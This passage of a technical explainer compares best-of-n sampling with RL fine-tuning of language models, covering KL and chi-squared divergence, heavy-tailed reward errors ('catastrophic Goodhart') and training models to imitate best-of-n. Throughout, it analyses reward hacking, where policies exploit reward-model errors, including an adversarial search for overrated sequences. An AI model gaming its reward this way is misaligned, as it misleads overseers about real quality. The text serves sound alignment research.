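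The guarantee is also weak for realistic reward models. If a reward model puts a quarter of pairs in the wrong order, n × e reaches 1 at n = 4, and the bound is then useless because two win rates can never differ by more than 1. Sriraman and Block rely on proofs rather than new experiments, but they point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated method or needed fewer samples.

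They extend their result to win rates against a different opponent, such as a strong commercial model. The extension requires that the opponent never makes an answer more than L times as likely as the base policy does, and the reward model's error then counts L times as much. When they criticise the earlier paper, they say a uniform limit of this kind is unlikely to hold for long answers, and the same doubt applies to their extension.

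### Avoiding reward hacking at large n

According to both papers, best-of-n eventually fails as n grows. Judging by win rate doesn't prevent this. In the example where 1% of answers are worthless, the reward model misorders only 2% of pairs, but best-of-100 wins 37% of the time, less than the base policy's 50%.

Sriraman and Block propose changing best-of-n to draw N answers, keep the top N/M by proxy reward (rounded up), and return one of these at random. When N is large, this is nearly the same as drawing from the top 1/M of the base policy's answers, as threshold sampling does. No answer becomes more than about M times as likely as under the base policy, so drawing more answers no longer exposes more of the reward model's mistakes. Their guarantee replaces the n × e × log(1/e) in the best-of-n guarantee with M × e, plus a 1/N term that disappears as N grows.

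Threshold sampling is a good policy here, although it did poorly in the comparison at equal KL, because the two comparisons hold different things fixed. Best-of-n is close to the best choice when we limit the KL. If we instead let no answer become more than M times likelier, the best choice for the proxy win rate is to draw only from the top 1/M of answers, because this makes each of them M times likelier. This second limit is the natural one if we are worried about a rare answer with a badly inflated score.

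The developer still has to choose M. With M = 10, the method returns a worthless answer about 10% of the time in the example, however large N is. With M = 100, the worthless answers make up the entire top group, and with a large N the method returns almost nothing else. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that M needs tuning, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where it is acceptable that performance can fall as n grows. They also prove that the method of Huang and colleagues can do far worse than theirs on win rate.

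### Divergences between whole numbers of samples

Best-of-n has a practical limitation as a baseline because n must be a whole number. Its KL jumps from 0 to 0.19 nats at n = 2, then to 0.43 at n = 3 and 0.64 at n = 4, so no best-of-n policy has the same KL as an RL policy at 0.3 nats.

Soft best-of-n, which picks among the n draws at random but favours high scores, can fill these gaps. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines the probability of picking answer i as proportional to e^(r_i/λ), where r_i is the answer's score, so a lower temperature λ favours high scores more strongly. With two draws whose scores differ by one point, the method returns the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at λ = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at λ = 0.1.

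As λ rises from zero, the policy moves from ordinary best-of-n back towards the base policy. With n = 2, we can therefore reach any KL between 0 and 0.19 nats by adjusting λ, and with n = 3 any KL up to 0.43 nats. If we keep λ fixed and increase n, the policy approaches the tilted policy with β = λ, which is the ideal solution of KL-penalised RL.

This flexibility removes some of the simplicity that made best-of-n a good baseline. The choice now depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. Two reward models with the same n and λ can give different KLs, and researchers have to estimate these because they have no general formula.

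Another option keeps the ranking and allows n to be fractional. Beirami and colleagues note that the formula for the exact probabilities of the best-of-n policy, F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n, still makes sense for any real n of at least 1. At n = 2.5, the KL formula gives 0.32 nats. It isn't obvious how to sample answers from this policy, but a researcher who only wants a point on the curve can reweight an existing pool of answers by their estimated quantiles. To generate answers, one can choose between best-of-2 and best-of-3 by tossing a fair coin. This wins 70.8% of the time, and because KL divergence is convex, its KL is at most the average of the two, or 0.31 nats.

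## Can KL divergence compare optimisation pressure across methods?

Comparing a best-of-n policy with an RL policy at the same KL is informative only if equal KL means roughly equal optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues doubted that this holds across algorithms. Their objection is sound, but every alternative measure also has problems.

### The case for KL

Researchers can measure KL in nats for both methods, and this scale doesn't depend on the units of the reward model's scores.

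KL also limits how far the averages of other properties of the answers can shift. The limit of σ√(2K) on the gain in reward applies to any numerical property whose tails under the base policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If answer length is roughly normal, a policy at 1 nat can't shift the average length by more than about 1.4 standard deviations, whichever method produced the policy.

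Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues and on Reddit summaries with several methods, and recorded the estimated KL and average answer length for each. Some models trained with DPO or IPO matched the win rate of a model trained to imitate best-of-n only by nearly doubling the length of their answers, and the estimated KL did not reflect such changes well. One reason may be that very different policies can have the same KL. Another is that a KL estimated from a limited sample may be wrong, and a model trained with a penalty on that estimate can learn to exploit its errors.

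### KL that buys no reward

RL can increase KL without increasing reward, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good phrasings, and the increase can be large. Suppose the base policy opens one answer in 1,000 with "Great question!", and the answers with this opening are no better or worse than the rest. A policy that always opens this way, and then continues as the base policy would, makes each of its answers 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy. Its KL is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but its reward is unchanged. Best-of-n would need about 2,700 samples to reach the same KL.

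Now suppose RL also improves the rest of the answer as much as best-of-16 does, with a KL of 1.84 nats. If the opening doesn't affect what follows, the KLs of the opening and the rest add up to 8.7 nats. A reward–KL plot would place this policy next to best-of-17,000, although the reward model has had no more influence on it than on best-of-16.

The error can make RL look better as well as worse. On the best-of-n curve used earlier, which has invented coefficients, gold reward is 0.90 at best-of-16, peaks at 4 nats, and falls to 0.77 by 8.7 nats. The RL policy in the example would still have a gold reward of 0.90 at 8.7 nats, so it would look much more resistant to overoptimisation than best-of-n. RL's later peak and slower decline in the experiment by Gao and colleagues could partly come from wasted KL stretching the curve to the right.

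A researcher can look for this kind of waste by breaking the KL down by token position, because the log ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens. In the example, almost 80% of the KL comes from the first few tokens. This breakdown will reveal a stock opening but not a change of tone that runs through the whole answer.

### Large proxy gains at almost no KL

In the opposite failure, a policy barely moves in KL but gets a very high proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can happen when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution has a heavy tail if, as t grows, the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a.

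Their theorem assumes that the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail and a finite average under the base policy, and that it depends only on the finished text. Then for any target reward, and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. To construct one, take all the answers that score above a high threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t, without changing their relative probabilities. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The cost in KL is about

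(c/t) × log[(c/t)/P(score > t)],

and with a heavy tail this goes to zero as t grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

For example, suppose scores start at 1 and the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. The base policy's average score is 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, base policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
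|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 16.5 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 16.5 | 0.00003 |

Best-of-2 averages only 1.8 on the same scores, at a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. If the scores had an exponential tail, which counts as light, the same construction would need a KL divergence of almost 10 nats at any high threshold.

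If the true reward has light tails, its average must approach the base policy's level as the KL goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no true gain "catastrophic Goodhart". This part of their argument doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow during an RL run. A real language model also has a finite number of possible answers, so its rewards are bounded and can resemble a heavy-tailed distribution only over some range.

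Their tests of two open reward models found mostly light tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched adversarially for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best was so improbable under Llama that a policy using it in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, for a reward gain of less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse cases.

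Best-of-n can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also studied a policy that keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of these answers falls back to the base policy's level if the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail. The same must happen to best-of-n as n grows, because it selects answers from ever higher in the proxy ranking. But best-of-n can make no answer more than n times as likely, so it needs many samples, and therefore a large KL, to reach that point. RL could in principle reach it with almost no KL, so good best-of-n results at 3 nats don't show that RL is safe at 3 nats.

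Light-tailed errors can also be a problem if they depend on answer quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. In one of their examples, true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is accurate except on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the average. On these it adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4. Nearly all the highest proxy scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of the selected answers approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is in fact 1, because the best middling answers need the smallest errors to pass the threshold, but either way stronger selection eventually stops helping.

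### Chi-squared divergence

One proposed replacement for KL is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers y from π, of π(y)/π₀(y), minus 1.

This is the coverage that Huang and colleagues use, minus 1. An answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average but as 999 in χ². For best-of-n without ties, the ratio is n·u^(n−1), and the integral gives

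χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

Mroueh proved that this is also an upper bound when answers repeat or tie. It grows like n/2, while KL grows like log n.

χ² limits the gain in reward under weaker conditions than KL does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ², and this holds for heavy tails as long as the variance is finite. In the table of heavy-tailed scores above, the KL falls from 0.15 to 0.00003 nats while χ² rises from 100,000 to a billion. A policy that looks almost unchanged by KL therefore looks extreme by χ².

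Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used χ² to guarantee a minimum true reward. Scale both rewards so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation there. The proxy then equals r times the true reward, plus a remainder that has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Optimisation can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so

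true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]/r.

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is better than the base policy. The table applies the bound to best-of-n with normally distributed proxy rewards. The last column gives the correlation above which it guarantees an improvement.

| n | KL (nats) | χ² | Correlation needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.42 |
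| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31.3 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 0.99 |

At n = 64, few reward models are likely to meet the condition. Best-of-64 may still improve the answers with a weaker reward model, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested χ² as a training penalty in place of KL. In their language-model experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37, and RL without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. With the best penalty strength, the median true reward over five random seeds was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². This gap is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and χ² worked over a wider range of penalty strengths. In four simulated control tasks, including traffic and insulin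 dosing, χ² beat KL every time when the penalty covered both the situations the policy reached and its actions there. When the penalty covered only the choice of action, as in ordinary RL on language models, the two were about level.

These results support χ² as a penalty, but they don't make it a good axis for comparing methods. The stock opening is still a problem, because its χ² is 999, about the same as best-of-2,000. χ² is also very hard to estimate for an RL policy. If the log ratios follow a normal distribution and the KL is 8 nats, the average ratio is about 9 million, and half of that comes from roughly one answer in 30,000, so a sample of a few thousand answers would usually give a far lower figure.

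The choice between KL and χ² can also change which method gets more reward. With normally distributed rewards, best-of-64 gains 2.34σ, while the tilted policy, which represents ideal RL, gains 2.52σ at the same KL. But the tilted policy's χ² is then about 570, against 31.3 for best-of-64. If we weaken the tilted policy until its χ² is also 31.3, it gains only 1.86σ. Both rankings are correct. They differ because KL mostly reflects typical changes in probability, while χ² mostly reflects the largest ones.

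### Proxy reward, win rate and compute

Another option is to put the proxy reward on the horizontal axis. The two methods looked more alike on this axis in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The stock opening is no longer a problem, because it doesn't change the proxy reward. The plot also shows directly how much of a given gain in proxy reward is real.

A proxy score doesn't measure how much of the base model's behaviour remains. Its units also differ between reward models, so scores must be rescaled before they can be compared. An average score may also not show which answers the reward came from. In the heavy-tailed example, one answer in a million can supply nearly all of it.

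The choice of axis also affects what we conclude about the KL penalty. In the same experiment, the penalty looks harmless when we plot gold reward against KL but harmful when we plot it against proxy reward, because penalised runs had higher proxy scores at the same gold reward.

Win rate under the proxy avoids the problem of units and is easy to relate to best-of-n. Without ties, best-of-n wins n times as often as it loses, so an RL policy that wins 90% of the time is selecting about as strongly as best-of-9. Win rate can also reveal the heavy-tailed trick, because moving 1% of answers to the very top multiplies the average score by 11 in the example but raises the win rate only from 50% to 50.5%.

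Very different policies can have the same win rate. One that always gives answers at the 90th percentile wins 90% of the time. So does one that gives the very best answers 80% of the time and median answers otherwise, but the second relies much more on the scores that are most likely to be inflated. Win rate also changes little at the top of the scale, where best-of-64 and best-of-1,000 differ by only 1.4 percentage points.

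Compute is the right axis for someone deciding which method to deploy. If an RL run uses as much compute as generating a million answers, its total compute falls below that of best-of-64 after about 16,000 queries, ignoring scoring. This comparison depends on traffic and hardware. Compute is also a poor measure of optimisation pressure, because a badly tuned run can use a great deal of it while the policy learns almost nothing.

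### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Some of the difficulty comes from comparing a sampling procedure with a trained model. Researchers can avoid this by training a model to give the answers that best-of-n would select. This model needs only one sample per query, and researchers can estimate its KL the same way they estimate an RL policy's.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n is the exact solution of RL with a KL penalty if the reward is the logarithm of the answer's quantile and the penalty strength β is 1/(n − 1), so best-of-64 corresponds to β = 1/63. This reward mainly penalises bad answers. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median gains 3.9 points, compared with only 0.7 for moving from the median to the 99th percentile. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n harder to exploit than ordinary RL.

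The simplest form of imitation is to fine-tune the base policy on best-of-n winners. Gui and colleagues found that this improved the model only marginally. They therefore added a second training signal from the best and worst of each batch. Under the true best-of-n policy, the log ratio of the best answer exceeds that of the worst by an average of

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 18.2 nats for n = 8. Training towards this gap makes much better use of the data, but on its own it has a loophole. The model can make both answers less likely, as long as the worst one falls further, and in practice the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Combining the two signals closed the loophole. The resulting model came closer to real best-of-n than models trained with either signal alone.

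Sessa and colleagues instead minimise a mixture of the KL divergences in both directions between the trained policy and best-of-n. One direction penalises the policy for missing answers that best-of-n would give, and the other penalises it for giving answers that best-of-n would avoid. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) also trains the policy to match best-of-n, but uses only the second direction.

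Sessa and colleagues also repeat the process. Applying best-of-2 to a best-of-2 policy gives best-of-4, and each further round doubles n. Twenty perfect rounds would reach best-of-1,048,576, which has a KL of 12.9 nats and would take too many samples to run directly in practice. Real rounds are imperfect, so the formula no longer gives the KL, but repeating the process is one way to extend a best-of-n baseline into the KL range where RL operates.

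On Gemma 7B, their method earned more reward at a given KL than REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm than PPO, at all four penalty strengths they tried. This comparison uses the reward they trained on, so it doesn't measure overoptimisation. They also compared two versions of their method that differed only in how the policy that each round is meant to improve on gets updated. Both gained reward at the same rate, but one used clearly less KL. So details of training can shift a reward–KL curve even when the target and the reward model stay the same.

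A model trained to imitate best-of-n is most useful alongside real best-of-n. If the imitation model performs worse than real best-of-n, the loss comes from training a network to copy the selection. If RL then performs worse than the imitation model, the likely causes are RL's objective and its tuning. On its own, the imitation model is a weaker baseline than best-of-n because it has settings to tune and may exceed the cap of n on the probability ratio.

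### How to make a fair comparison

The following procedure doesn't make KL a perfect measure, but it avoids the known errors and shows when the choice of axis matters.

1. Use the same base policy, sampling temperature, prompts and reward model for both methods. The RL run must start from the policy that supplies the best-of-n samples, and the prompts should be new to the reward model and to the RL run.

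2. Draw one pool of answers per prompt, several times as large as the largest n, and use the subset-average estimator.

3. Measure KL over whole answers for both methods. For RL, sample new answers from several checkpoints and break their KL down by token position.

4. Check the pool for repeated answers and tied scores. If they are common enough to matter at the largest n, estimate the KL of best-of-n instead of using the formula.

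5. Take the true reward from a judge that played no part in training or selection, and check a sample of its verdicts with people, including some from the most heavily optimised policies. Record answer length too, since KL can miss large changes in it.

6. Base the error bars on the differences between the methods on each prompt. Repeat the RL run with several random seeds, because variation between prompts doesn't show how much one training run differs from another.

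7. Plot the true reward against both KL and proxy reward. If RL is worse than best-of-n at equal KL but level at equal proxy reward, it has probably moved in ways that don't affect the reward. If it is also worse at equal proxy reward, it is finding more answers that the reward model overrates, which is stronger evidence of a problem.

8. Limit claims about the two methods at equal KL to the range that best-of-n reached, and label any best-of-n curve beyond it as an extrapolation.
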